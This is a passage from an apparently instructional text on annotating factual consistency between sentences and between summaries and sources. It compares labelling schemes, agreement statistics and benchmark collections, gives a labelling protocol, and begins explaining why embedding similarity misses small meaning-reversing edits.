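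Agreement fell when Dolan and Brockett gave raters more precise instructions, though one would expect it to rise. A checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other frustrated the raters and slowed them down. Lists of grammatical changes to ignore mostly led to a "collapse" in agreement. One firm rule did help. Raters were told to treat a pronoun or short description as equal to the full name it stands for, so "the company" could match "SCC".

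The drop in agreement is sometimes a reason to keep instructions loose, depending on what the labels are for. Two people can easily agree that two sentences are "about the same" if neither has to decide whether "may have helped" and "had helped" differ. The checkbox required labellers to make a distinction that fact-checkers need, and the lower agreement suggests that this is hard to do quickly.

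### A score from 0 to 5

Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, replaced the yes-or-no judgment with a similarity grade that doesn't depend on the order of the two sentences. Their task, Semantic Textual Similarity, became a regular part of SemEval, a series of contests for language-processing programs. The instructions for a later round, *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, give an example for each point on the scale.

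| Score | Meaning | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink", with "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent; only unimportant details differ | "In May 2010, the troops attempted to invade Kabul", with "The US army invaded Kabul on May 7th last year, 2010" |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent; something important differs or is missing | John says he is "considered a witness but not a suspect", with John saying he is "not a suspect anymore" |
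| 2 | Not equivalent, but some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups", with "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Same topic only | A woman plays the violin, with a young lady who enjoys the guitar |
| 0 | Different topics | Riding horses at dawn, with the beauty of the sunrise |

The example for 4 should worry anyone who checks news. In the first sentence, troops attempt to invade a city and may have failed, while in the second they succeed. Under the published scale, this difference is an unimportant detail. An annotator who learned the scale from this example would probably also give a 4 to the "had helped" version, which accuses two men of a crime by turning something uncertain into something that happened. The short version is a safe summary, but it would probably get a 4 too, for dropping the day and the number of arrests.

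The example for 3 has a similar problem. "Not a suspect anymore" implies that John used to be one, which the other sentence doesn't say. A harmless summary that leaves out one important fact would also get a 3. Supported and unsupported claims can get the same score, so no cut-off separates them.

The scores come from crowdworkers. For the first round, Agirre and colleagues hired people with a 95% approval record who had passed a six-pair test, and paid them 20 cents for every five pairs. In the last batch, the workers took about 23 seconds per pair. The organisers had already scored one pair in each set of five, and they discarded the work of anyone whose scores had a correlation below 0.5 with their own. Each pair's official score was the average of five ratings.

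The organisers considered using pairs from the PASCAL entailment contests but left them out because the second text was typically much shorter than the first. A summary is also usually much shorter than its source. The organisers reused 1,500 pairs from the Microsoft corpus, choosing them to cover a range of wording overlap.

To score a program, the organisers computed the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human averages:

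$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the human score for pair $i$, $y_i$ is the program's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Adding a point to all the program's scores doesn't change it, and mistakes among the most similar pairs lower it only slightly. If the human scores for six pairs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program gets the first four right but swaps the last two, the correlation is still 0.94. That may be fine for a search engine, but nearly all of a fact-checker's hard cases are at the top of the scale.

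### Four labels and three flags

*Annotation guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) uses a scale from 1 to 4 to keep more of the detail. A pair gets a 4 if one statement could replace the other in any reasonable context without changing the meaning. A 3 means the two match in their present context but wouldn't everywhere. For example, "911" and "the emergency services number" are a 3, since other countries use other numbers. A 2 is for related statements that aren't paraphrases, and a 1 is for unrelated ones.

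Many pairs narrowly fail the substitution test, so annotators can add flags to a 4:

- An arrow (> or <) points to the more general statement. Annotators use it when the detailed statement can give way to the general one in any context, but the reverse swap would add information.
- The letter s marks a difference in style or tone, including politeness, slang and strength.
- The letter i marks a minor deviation, such as "this" for "that", or a traceable change of tense or number.

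If the source is written first, the short version of the harbour sentence gets 4>. This label marks the one-way entailment that a summary needs, which neither of the older schemes records. A rewording that kept everything and added "both dock workers" would get 4<, because the claim says more than its source. If it also dropped "on Tuesday", each sentence would have a detail the other lacked, and the label would fall to 3. The "three" version presumably gets a 2, because it gives different information about the same event.

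Kanerva and colleagues tell annotators to use the style flag when one statement is hedged and the other is confident. One of their examples, labelled 4s, pairs "My package will arrive today" with the same statement plus "probably". This rule is a problem for the "had helped" version, because it treats turning the police's suspicion into a fact as a difference of style. The full rewrite might well get 4s too, because "heist" and "males" belong to different registers from "robbery" and "men".

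Another of their examples, however, gets a 2. One news headline reports that aircraft parts found in the sea are confirmed to be from a missing Chilean plane, and the other reports only remains that suggest this. The 2 follows from a rule for contradictory information and for situations that have changed in the meantime. So an annotator who thought the two harbour sentences came from different stages of the investigation could also choose a 2. But the general instructions are to prefer the higher label when two seem justified, which favours 4s.

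The source of the pairs helps explain the hedging rule. *Towards diverse and contextually anchored paraphrase modeling* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2023) describes the finished corpus of 104,645 Finnish pairs, 82% of them from alternative subtitles for the same films and television episodes. A "probably" that appears in only one version of a subtitle seldom matters, but in a crime report it can matter more than anything else in the sentence. The minor-deviation flag needs the same caution. "We parked here" and "We will be parking here" get 4i, so a headline saying that police have charged a man could get the same label when the source says only that they plan to charge him.

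Kanerva and colleagues suggest that a search tool could treat a pair flagged for a minor deviation as a full paraphrase, while a program that rewrites text should treat it as a 2. A single 0-to-5 score doesn't allow that choice, because users can't tell from a 4 why the annotator chose it.

Such a detailed scale makes it harder for annotators to agree. At least two annotators independently labelled each of 2,025 pairs, and the team then settled on a consensus label. Individual labels matched the consensus 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, but this agreement is somewhat inflated because each annotator helped to produce the consensus. Between pairs of annotators, kappa averaged only 0.42. The published figures imply that two annotators chose exactly the same label and flags for a little over half of the pairs. Leaving out the s and i flags raised the pairwise kappa only to 0.45, so most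 of the disagreement has other sources.

These numbers don't show that Turku's linguists were worse judges than Microsoft's raters. The linguists chose among many more labels, and 98% of their pairs were paraphrases of some kind, so nearly all their decisions required fine distinctions. A separate check gives a better idea of the difficulty. Annotators could rewrite a faulty pair to make it a plain 4, but when colleagues later labelled 500 of these rewrites without knowing what they were, only 78% got that label.

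### Two questions, or marked words

A newer approach is to ask about meaning and fluency separately. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, needed paraphrases with exactly the same meaning for an experiment on language models. A model produced 300 of them in English and translated them into Serbian and Russian, and two native speakers per language checked them. For each pair, they answered yes or no to whether both sentences made the same factual claim, and separately to whether the paraphrase sounded natural. If the source says the committee approved the budget, "The committee voted to reject the budget" sounds natural but changes the claim, while "Committee voted approval to budget" keeps the claim but sounds unnatural. On a single scale, an annotator might mark both down by about the same amount.

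Karne also listed the changes that must get a "no" for meaning, including a changed number, an added or removed negation, a swap of subject and object, and a change of modality (such as from "may" to "will"). Both unsupported versions of the harbour sentence fail on meaning, as does the short version, because leaving out a date counts as a change. The full rewrite passes on meaning but would probably fail on naturalness, since few native speakers would write "a pair of the five males they had detained in its wake". If a pair failed on either question, the checker supplied a corrected paraphrase and a note on what had changed, which are often more useful than the label.

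Agreement figures for such checks depend heavily on the formula used. For Russian, both checkers accepted 87 of the 100 shared pairs, both flagged 2, and only one of them flagged the other 11. Karne reports agreement of 0.87 using Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when nearly all the answers are the same. Kappa on the same counts is between 0.21 and 0.24, depending on how the 11 were split between the checkers. For Serbian, AC1 is 0.63 and kappa is around 0.4. English agreement was perfect, but the checkers flagged only one pair in the whole overlap, so the result barely tests their agreement. The difference between Karne's 0.87 and Microsoft's 0.62 mostly reflects the different formulas.

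Annotators can also mark the words that differ. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025) uses this method on documents in several languages, where a bad translation or a missed update can make the versions differ in meaning. Annotators mark each differing stretch of text and grade it from 1, for a minor detail, to 5, for complete dissimilarity. This is the reverse of the similarity scale, where high numbers are good. For the harbour sentence, the annotator would mark "may have" and "had" and decide how serious the change is. This method records where the problem is and how much it matters, but it takes much more work per pair.

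The table applies the written rules for whole-pair labels to the four rewordings. No annotators have scored these sentences, so the entries are interpretations of the rules.

| Rewording | Source supports it? | Microsoft | Similarity, 0–5 | Turku | Karne: same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | Yes | Equivalent | 5 | 4 or 4s | Yes |
| Short version | Yes | Equivalent | 4 | 4> | No |
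| "Had helped" | No | Either | 4 | 4s | No |
| "Three" | No | Either | 3 or 4 | 2 | No |

None of the four schemes separates the supported claims from the unsupported ones in every row. Microsoft's label leaves out the direction, type and severity of a difference. The similarity score roughly measures the size of a difference, but a large difference in wording or topic can be harmless and a small one can be serious. Turku's arrows show direction, but its style flag doesn't distinguish slang from lost hedges. Karne's rule is strict about the right changes but ignores direction, so it treats a fair omission the same as a false claim.

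### When annotators disagree

The scores described so far represent a typical annotator's answer, but annotators often disagree too much for any answer to be typical. In one pair from a well-known similarity benchmark, the first sentence has a man carrying a canoe with a dog, and the second has a dog carrying a man in a canoe. The official score is 1.8, but when Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked 15 specialists to score the pair again for *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, their answers ranged from 0 to 3.5. The specialists were unsure how much the swap of roles matters when the words are nearly the same. They would probably also disagree about the version of the harbour sentence in which the suspects accuse the police.

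Averaging the scores hides such splits between annotators. Wang and colleagues point out that five scores of 3 have a mean of 3, but so do one score of 1 and four of 3.5. In the second case, nobody chose 3, and four of the five annotators thought the sentences were closer in meaning than a 3 would indicate.

The researchers then had four trained linguists score 14,951 Chinese pairs. For 40% of these, the standard deviation of the four scores was above half a point. That share is higher than in ordinary data because the researchers had picked pairs likely to be difficult to score. But the disagreement persisted even though they had used linguists rather than crowdworkers to rule out carelessness.

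*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that treats disagreement between annotators as part of the data. In one of its datasets, the same four annotators scored 500 pairs of questions from −5 to 5 and briefly explained each score. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, is more than two points from any of their scores.

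Programs in the contest had to predict either the distribution of scores or each annotator's own score. The organisers judged a predicted distribution by how far along the scale its scores would have to move to match the real ones. For the alien pair, a program that assigned all its probability to 1, which is close to the mean, would be off by 3.25 points on average.

Some of this disagreement comes from annotators' habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, analysed the same 500 pairs and found that one annotator gave low scores 59.2% of the time, while another gave high scores 79.2% of the time. The annotators also had habits in how they explained their scores. With the content of the questions largely filtered out, a classifier given a single score and explanation identified which of the four annotators had written it 87.5% of the time, compared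 with 25% by guessing. With ten of an annotator's answers averaged together, it was always right.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the differences are information and not noise. They make a good case that the differences are stable, but stable differences may not be legitimate, because a person can misread an instruction in the same way 500 times. For example, an annotator who ignores every "may" will be consistent but unsuitable for checking crime reports.

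Annotators can also differ consistently because of their background knowledge. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators rated how well simplified sentences kept the legal meaning of the originals. Three scored alike and often gave a perfect 10, while the other two followed a different pattern. One suggested reason is that people who know the field can fill in context and case law that the sentence leaves out, which amounts to a larger $B$ in the entailment formula. Averaging the five scores wouldn't settle how much a reader may be expected to know.

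If every annotator scores the same pairs, a team can subtract each person's average score to remove consistent differences in strictness. The remaining disagreements are more likely to be about the pairs themselves, and annotators' explanations help to interpret them. Leonardelli and colleagues also used a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators gave entailment labels with reasons and, in a second round, judged whether each label and its reason were valid. An annotator who later rejects their own label probably made a mistake. If the annotator stands by the label and others accept the reason, the pair may really have two readings, and an editor should probably reword the claim.

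### Choosing a scale

For checking a claim against its source, none of these scales works better than the two-way entailment test from the element-by-element check. Turku's arrows record almost the same information and would work equally well if annotators treated dropping a hedge as a change of meaning. Karne's list of forbidden changes is worth using, except for its ban on omissions.

Karne's two questions are better suited to rewordings that must keep all of the source's meaning, such as an indirect quotation. They also work for checking a batch of machine-written paraphrases, because stiff prose and false statements need different repairs. For long documents that should match throughout, such as two language versions of an official notice, marking the words where the meaning differs is worth the extra effort, because a label of "different" doesn't show where the mistake is.

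The 0-to-5 score is best kept for ranking, as in the first pass of a duplicate search. The individual scores are worth storing along with the average, because an average of 3 should be treated differently when the annotators agree than when they are split. The Microsoft labels are still useful for comparing a new program with twenty years of earlier ones, but a good result on them is no evidence that the program would detect a changed date.

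## Labelling summaries against their sources

An annotator comparing two sentences can see both at once, but the source of a summary is usually a whole article, so the annotator has to find the passage that supports each claim. Before calling a claim unsupported, the annotator also has to be reasonably sure that no such passage exists. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence takes more time than any other part of the job.

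The evidence may also be spread across the article. Suppose the full harbour article says in its second paragraph that police arrested five men, and in its last that they released three of them on Tuesday night. Together, these sentences support the claim that two men are still in custody, provided the article reports no other arrests or releases. The article also supports each part of "The two men who may have helped to plan the robbery are still in custody", but not the whole claim, because it doesn't say which three men police released.

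Language models make this kind of mistake with real articles. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, golfers made five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a 2002 record, and Camilo Villegas made two of the five. In the summary, Villegas tied the record with his two. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a passage that mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o placed the song on the album.

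Most supported sentences are easier than this. Ding and colleagues call a sentence explicitly supported if the document contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it, and implicitly supported if it follows from the document in some other way. In their collection of machine-written summaries, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly.

Both teams built tools that highlight the source passages most relevant to a chosen part of the summary. This saves time, but the tools may not highlight a paragraph that undermines the claim but uses different words, such as a late one reporting that police have released someone. Annotators should read the whole article before using the highlights.

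### Seven types of error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts the errors in machine-written news summaries into seven types. It illustrates them with a short text in which the US Food and Drug Administration approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, then identify possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. The scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

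| Type | What is wrong | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | What happened | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | Who or what took part, or in which role | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | A sentence on the Ebola approval, then "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely" |
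| Discourse link | The order of events, or a causal link | Scientists show successful trials, "then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

In the coreference example, "they" should be the scientists, but the summary never mentions any.

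Most of the harbour rewordings fit these types. Swapping the police and the suspects is an entity error, and adding "because" is a discourse link error. Changing "may have helped" to "helped" is a circumstance error, the same type as a wrong date, so the totals for each type can't show how often summaries lose a hedge. Dropping "Police said" doesn't clearly fit any type.

Pagnoni and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles. Half the articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, and half from the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also used. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 4,942 sentences, reading it within the full summary. They first decided whether the article supported the sentence, and chose one or more error types only if it didn't. They had to score 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept checking them with deliberately damaged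 sentences.

Among the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 43% had an error in at least one sentence, as did 92% of the BBC summaries. The summarising programs date from 2020 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current programs make errors.

### How the three agreement figures fit together

Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 among crowdworkers on whether a sentence is factual, and 0.39 on the type of error. Kappa between the workers' majority and an expert was 0.86. It seems odd that the majority agreed almost perfectly with an expert when the workers agreed only moderately with each other.

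The 0.58 describes individual workers. On average, 91% of them sided with the majority. When three people split, one of them is in the minority, so a 9% minority means that they split on about 27% of the sentences. In a split, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives the agreement between two workers chosen at random:

$$p_o = 1 - 0.27 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.82$$

A kappa of 0.58 then implies chance agreement of about 0.57, the level expected if workers rejected roughly 31% of the sentences.

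The 0.86 describes a vote, and voting cancels out many individual slips. Suppose each worker is wrong on 10% of sentences, independently of the others. Two workers would then agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them, the same as the observed figure. But the majority is wrong only when at least two workers are wrong together:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

An error rate of about 3% would give a kappa of just over 0.9 against a perfect expert. The real figure, which comes from one expert and only 201 sentences, is somewhat lower, probably because workers tend to miss the same errors and experts make mistakes too. An earlier study that Pagnoni and colleagues cite reached only 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 with over nine, so training and clear instructions may help more than adding workers.

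The 0.39 covers only sentences that all three workers had rejected. For each one, they chose among eight labels (the seven types and "other") to say what was wrong. The boundaries between some labels are unclear. If a summary says that police charged a man when the article says they arrested him, a worker could label the error a wrong relation or new information, and workers often confused those two types.

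Workers also tended to overlook pronoun errors. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and can easily miss that the summary doesn't identify them. The majority vote is therefore good enough for deciding whether there is an error, but a single worker's label and a ranking of error types are much less reliable.

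### One label for the whole summary

Pagnoni and colleagues also had workers rate whole summaries on a scale, but agreement was lower and the ratings didn't show where the errors were. *Averaging Bias* suggests that an annotator who gives a single label may also pass a summary as mostly right when one of its three sentences is unsupported, even though the strict rule makes that summary unfaithful.

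To test this, Huajian Zhang, Yiyang Feng and Jiawei Zhou had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. They then compared each summary's existing label with the average and the lowest of its sentence judgments. If annotators had followed the strict rule, the lowest should have matched better. The average matched better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. The researchers also reread 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled "faithful", and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

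The missed errors are real, but the evidence that human annotators average is weaker than it looks. The clearest result came from the HaluEval collection, which Ding and colleagues list as annotated by ChatGPT rather than people. In the other collection where all five models favoured the average, more than half of the sentences in a manual check were fragments or otherwise too unclear to label. A single label is still the riskier choice, because it doesn't show whether the annotator checked every sentence.

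### Labels for doubtful cases

Bao and colleagues wanted labels that allow for doubt. Their annotators marked stretches of text in summaries by ten language models and chose from three labels for each stretch. Unmarked text counts as consistent.

- Benign: the source doesn't support it, but common knowledge or reasoning does, and readers would accept it. For example, "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden".
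- Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is an error at all. A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".
- Unwanted: a clear error that isn't benign. "The Earth was believed flat" becomes "The Earth was flat."

Bao and colleagues labelled each summary with the worst label an annotator had given to any part of it. From worst to best, the labels were unwanted, questionable, benign and consistent. A summary with four benign additions and one false date therefore counts as unwanted. This method applies the strict rule, but it can make annotators seem to agree more than they do. If one annotator objects only to a date and another only to a name, both have labelled the summary unwanted, although they disagree about what is wrong with it.

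Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows the number of annotators to vary. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels alone. It fell to 0.679 when they added the benign cases to the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also included questionable cases as a third class. The earlier figures are higher because they leave out the cases on which the annotators were most likely to disagree.

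The annotators first worked independently and then discussed their disagreements, but could keep any label they were confident in. Agreement in the first round was as low as 0, no better than chance, even though half the annotators had published research on hallucinations. The three published figures appear to describe the labels after discussion, so they aren't directly comparable with the FRANK study's 0.58, which describes independent labels.

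FaithBench is also deliberately difficult. Bao and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the summaries and selected source passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. This selection makes low accuracy almost inevitable, even for good checkers. Suppose two checkers are each right on 90% of ordinary summaries and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of summaries. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so each has an accuracy of 50% on the disputed summaries.

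Balanced accuracies near 50% on FaithBench therefore don't describe how checkers perform on ordinary summaries. Some checkers that weren't used in the selection also did badly, which suggests that many of the cases really are hard. The summarising models' error rates are equally unrepresentative because they come from the same selection. GPT-4o, for example, had an unwanted error in 39% of these summaries.

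Ding and colleagues relabelled some of the same material and object that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective. One source gives the year only as the 46th of the Booker Prize, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. All of Bao's annotators accepted this as consistent, though a reader would have to look up the year. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, the annotator labels the date as dependent on outside knowledge and has to cite a reliable web page that confirms it.

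Annotators label a sentence ambiguous only if different readings lead to different labels, and they record the label for each reading. In one source, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changes this to "Syrian airspace", which is right or wrong depending on which country "its" refers to.

These labels are easier to check than a judgement about what readers would welcome. But one of Ding and colleagues' rules is too loose for news. They treat quotations and citations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents as fact. Under that rule, the harbour summary could drop "Police said".

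### Judging only the edit

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, found many wrong labels in AggreFact, an established collection of labelled news summaries. They checked 101 summaries that were labelled "consistent" but that GPT-4 had rejected. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, so at least 6% of the collection's labels were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the check covered only errors that GPT-4 flagged and didn't look for good summaries labelled "inconsistent".

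Laban and colleagues blame the difficulty of reading a whole document with enough care. For their own collection, SummEdits, they designed a procedure that removes most of the repeated reading:

1. An annotator reads a document and a short "seed" summary of it, and discards the seed if it has any factual or stylistic flaw.
2. A language model makes many slightly edited versions of the seed. Laban and colleagues recommend about 30.
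3. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline.

In one verified seed, for example, the European Commission's employees are "forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. An annotator who has just checked this seed can quickly see that changing "forced" to "instructed" is acceptable and changing it to "not required" is an error. The annotator still needs the source document, because an edit may add information that the source supports but the seed leaves out.

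The finished collection has 6,348 edited summaries in ten fields, including news, US bills and Shakespeare's plays. At least a fifth of the cases in each field had more than one annotator. Kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 without the cases any annotator called borderline. As in FaithBench, some of the high agreement comes from leaving out doubtful cases, although here they were only about 6% of the total. Each field cost about \$300 to label. Laban and colleagues estimate that labelling a similar set by Pagnoni and colleagues' method would have cost \$6,000.

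The edits don't closely resemble natural errors. ChatGPT wrote all of them, and 78% of the inconsistent versions have a changed name or phrase, 48% an antonym, 22% an invented fact and 18% an added negation. These figures total more than 100% because many versions contain several kinds of change, which also makes those versions easier to catch. None of the four categories covers wrong pronouns or false links between sentences, which made up about 13% of the errors in the FRANK study. Added negations are probably too common, since Kovatchev and colleagues found few of them in real pairs of news sentences.

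The procedure also discards natural errors. ChatGPT wrote the seeds in five of the fields, and the annotators threw out the 17.8% of these that were factually inconsistent with the document. A team using this method could keep the rejected seeds as a second, smaller test set.

The artificial edits are well suited to testing whether a checker detects a one-word change that reverses a claim. But Laban and colleagues acknowledge that these edits can't show how often a summarising program makes such a mistake.

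### Turning different scales into yes or no

To test a checker on several collections, researchers need a common label. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) converted the labels in 11 collections to a yes-or-no label for whether the source supports the whole text. These include SummEval and QAGS, two sets of news summaries; FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia; and PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words.

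| Collection | Original labels | Rule for "consistent" | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Three votes per sentence | The majority accepts every sentence | 33% |
| QAGS | Three votes per sentence | The majority accepts every sentence | 48% |
| Maynez and colleagues | Three judgments per summary | The majority finds nothing unsupported | 10% |
| SummEval | Scores from 1 to 5 | All three experts give a 5 | 82% |
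| FEVER | Supported, refuted or not enough information | Supported | 35% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase or not | Paraphrase | 44% |

These rules can give the same borderline summary opposite labels. Suppose two of three judges fully accept a one-sentence summary and the third has a small doubt. The summary is consistent under the FRANK rule because the majority accepts it, but inconsistent under the SummEval rule if the third judge gives it a 4. Someone who uses the combined collection sees only the yes-or-no label, so they can't tell a minor doubt from a reversed claim.

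The result also depends on whether votes are counted by sentence or by summary. If a summary has three sentences and each of three annotators rejects a different one, every sentence still has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so the FRANK rule passes the summary. Yet all three annotators think the summary contains an error, so a vote on the whole summary would reject it unanimously.

The PAWS rule is also questionable, because it would count a fair omission as inconsistent. Honovich and colleagues recognise this, but argue that when two sentences in PAWS are not paraphrases, they usually contradict each other.

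A manual check of some of the original labels found errors in 10 of 100 randomly sampled cases, and in 35 of 80 cases where the three best checkers all disagreed with the label. A checker's correct answer can therefore be marked wrong, especially on the hardest cases.

### Faithful or correct

Labels can also be consistent but answer the wrong question. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this with 900 answers by language models to general-knowledge questions. Each question came with a short reference answer or a set of them. Write $R$ for the reference and $c$ for a claim in the model's answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it has at least one claim for which

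$$R \not\models c,$$

meaning that the reference doesn't support the claim. It fails on correctness if it has at least one claim for which

$$R \models \neg c \quad \text{or} \quad c \text{ is specific, verifiable and false.}$$

In one of their examples, the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference answer is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails on faithfulness but passes on correctness. When the question is what the capital of France is, the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" fails on both.

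One annotator labelled all 900 answers for correctness, looking facts up where necessary. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. Valjakka and colleagues then gave the same answers to seven language models, with different instructions. When they told GPT-5.4 to reject anything the reference didn't support, it rejected 381 answers that the human annotator had accepted and accepted 4 that the human annotator had rejected. When they told it to judge correctness, the counts were 76 and 47.

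The instructions made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.7 than to GPT-5.4. Claude wrongly rejected 84 answers under the faithfulness instructions and 54 under the others. GPT-5.4 may just have followed the instructions more literally. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show which model judged faithfulness more accurately.

Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right goal for summaries. Annotators labelling summaries are more likely to make the opposite mistake, checking whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it. If a summary adds that the two harbour suspects are dock workers, an annotator may look this up, find that it is true and wrongly mark the sentence as supported. Agreement between two annotators won't reveal the mistake if both looked it up.

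### A labelling protocol

The following steps suit a small team that labels news summaries.

1. Write down the question and the rules before anyone starts. For a summary, the question is whether the article supports each claim. The rules should say how much outside knowledge annotators may assume, how far they may accept rounding, and that losing a hedge or an attribution counts as an error.

2. Label each sentence in the context of the whole summary. Check its individual statements separately, and give the sentence the worst label that any of them receives. A summary passes only if all its sentences do.

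3. Use five labels: supported, contradicted, unsupported, dependent on outside knowledge, and ambiguous. Require a link for outside knowledge and a label for each reading of an ambiguous sentence. Allow a separate flag for sentences that are supported but misleading. Error types are optional, and useful mainly for finding out what a summarising program does badly.

4. Record the evidence. Annotators should read the whole article first and then copy every passage that a claim depends on. For an unsupported claim, they should note the words at fault and the closest passage. In the custody example, they would copy the sentences about the arrests and the releases, and note that neither identifies the men who are still in custody.

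5. Have at least two people label everything independently, and save their answers before they see each other's. With crowdworkers, use three and take the majority for each sentence.

6. Hold a second round in which annotators compare evidence and may change their labels, but don't have to. Include cases where a language model disagrees with them, whether it was stricter or more lenient, and a random sample of cases that nobody disputed. Ding and colleagues used a second reviewer and five language models to catch errors, and an outside reader still corrected dozens of labels.

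7. Send the remaining disagreements to a third person, who reads the evidence and the reasons. If one annotator overlooked a passage or misapplied a rule, correct the label. If both readings are reasonable, label the sentence ambiguous and keep the original answers.

8. Report agreement from the first round, before any discussion, with all the labels included. Then give it for "supported" against everything else, because that is the decision most users need. If a figure leaves out doubtful cases, say how many. Publish the number of cases with each label too, since kappa depends on how common the labels are. Agreement after discussion, or between a majority and an expert, needs its own figure.

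9. Publish the rule for converting the labels to yes or no, along with the original labels. A newspaper might reject everything except "supported", while a team testing a checker might set the ambiguous sentences aside and score them separately.

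## Why embedding similarity misses small edits that change the meaning

Labelling by hand takes at least two careful readers, so many teams compute a similarity score instead, usually the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings. This takes little time or compute and needs no labels, but it often scores a harmless rewrite lower than a version in which a one-word change reverses the claim.

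### How a sentence becomes a list of numbers

An embedding model first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each. A series of layers then adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "charge" gets different numbers in "a murder charge" and "charge the phone". The model then turns the token vectors into a single vector for the sentence, a step called pooling. Many models average the token vectors, while others use the vector of a marker token that they add to the text.

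Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training brings the two vectors in each pair closer and pushes other texts away. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common formula for this. For a text $q$, a matching text $p^+$ and non-matching texts $p^-$, training tries to reduce the loss

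$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)} + \sum e^{\cos(q,\,p^-)}}.$$

The cosine of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The simplest sentence vector needs no training. It has one position for each word in the vocabulary and records how often that word occurs. If no word occurs twice, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. Take this source, which has twelve different words:

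> Police said two men arrested after the harbour robbery will face charges.

| Rewording | Calculation | Cosine | Source supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" becomes "three" | 11/12 | 0.92 | No |
| "Will" becomes "will not" | 12/√(12 × 13) | 0.96 | No |
| Two men said police arrested after the harbour robbery will face charges. | 12/12 | 1.00 | No |
| Officers said a pair detained over the port heist will be prosecuted. | 3/12 | 0.25 | Yes |

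All three unsupported claims score far above the supported one, so the AUROC is 0.

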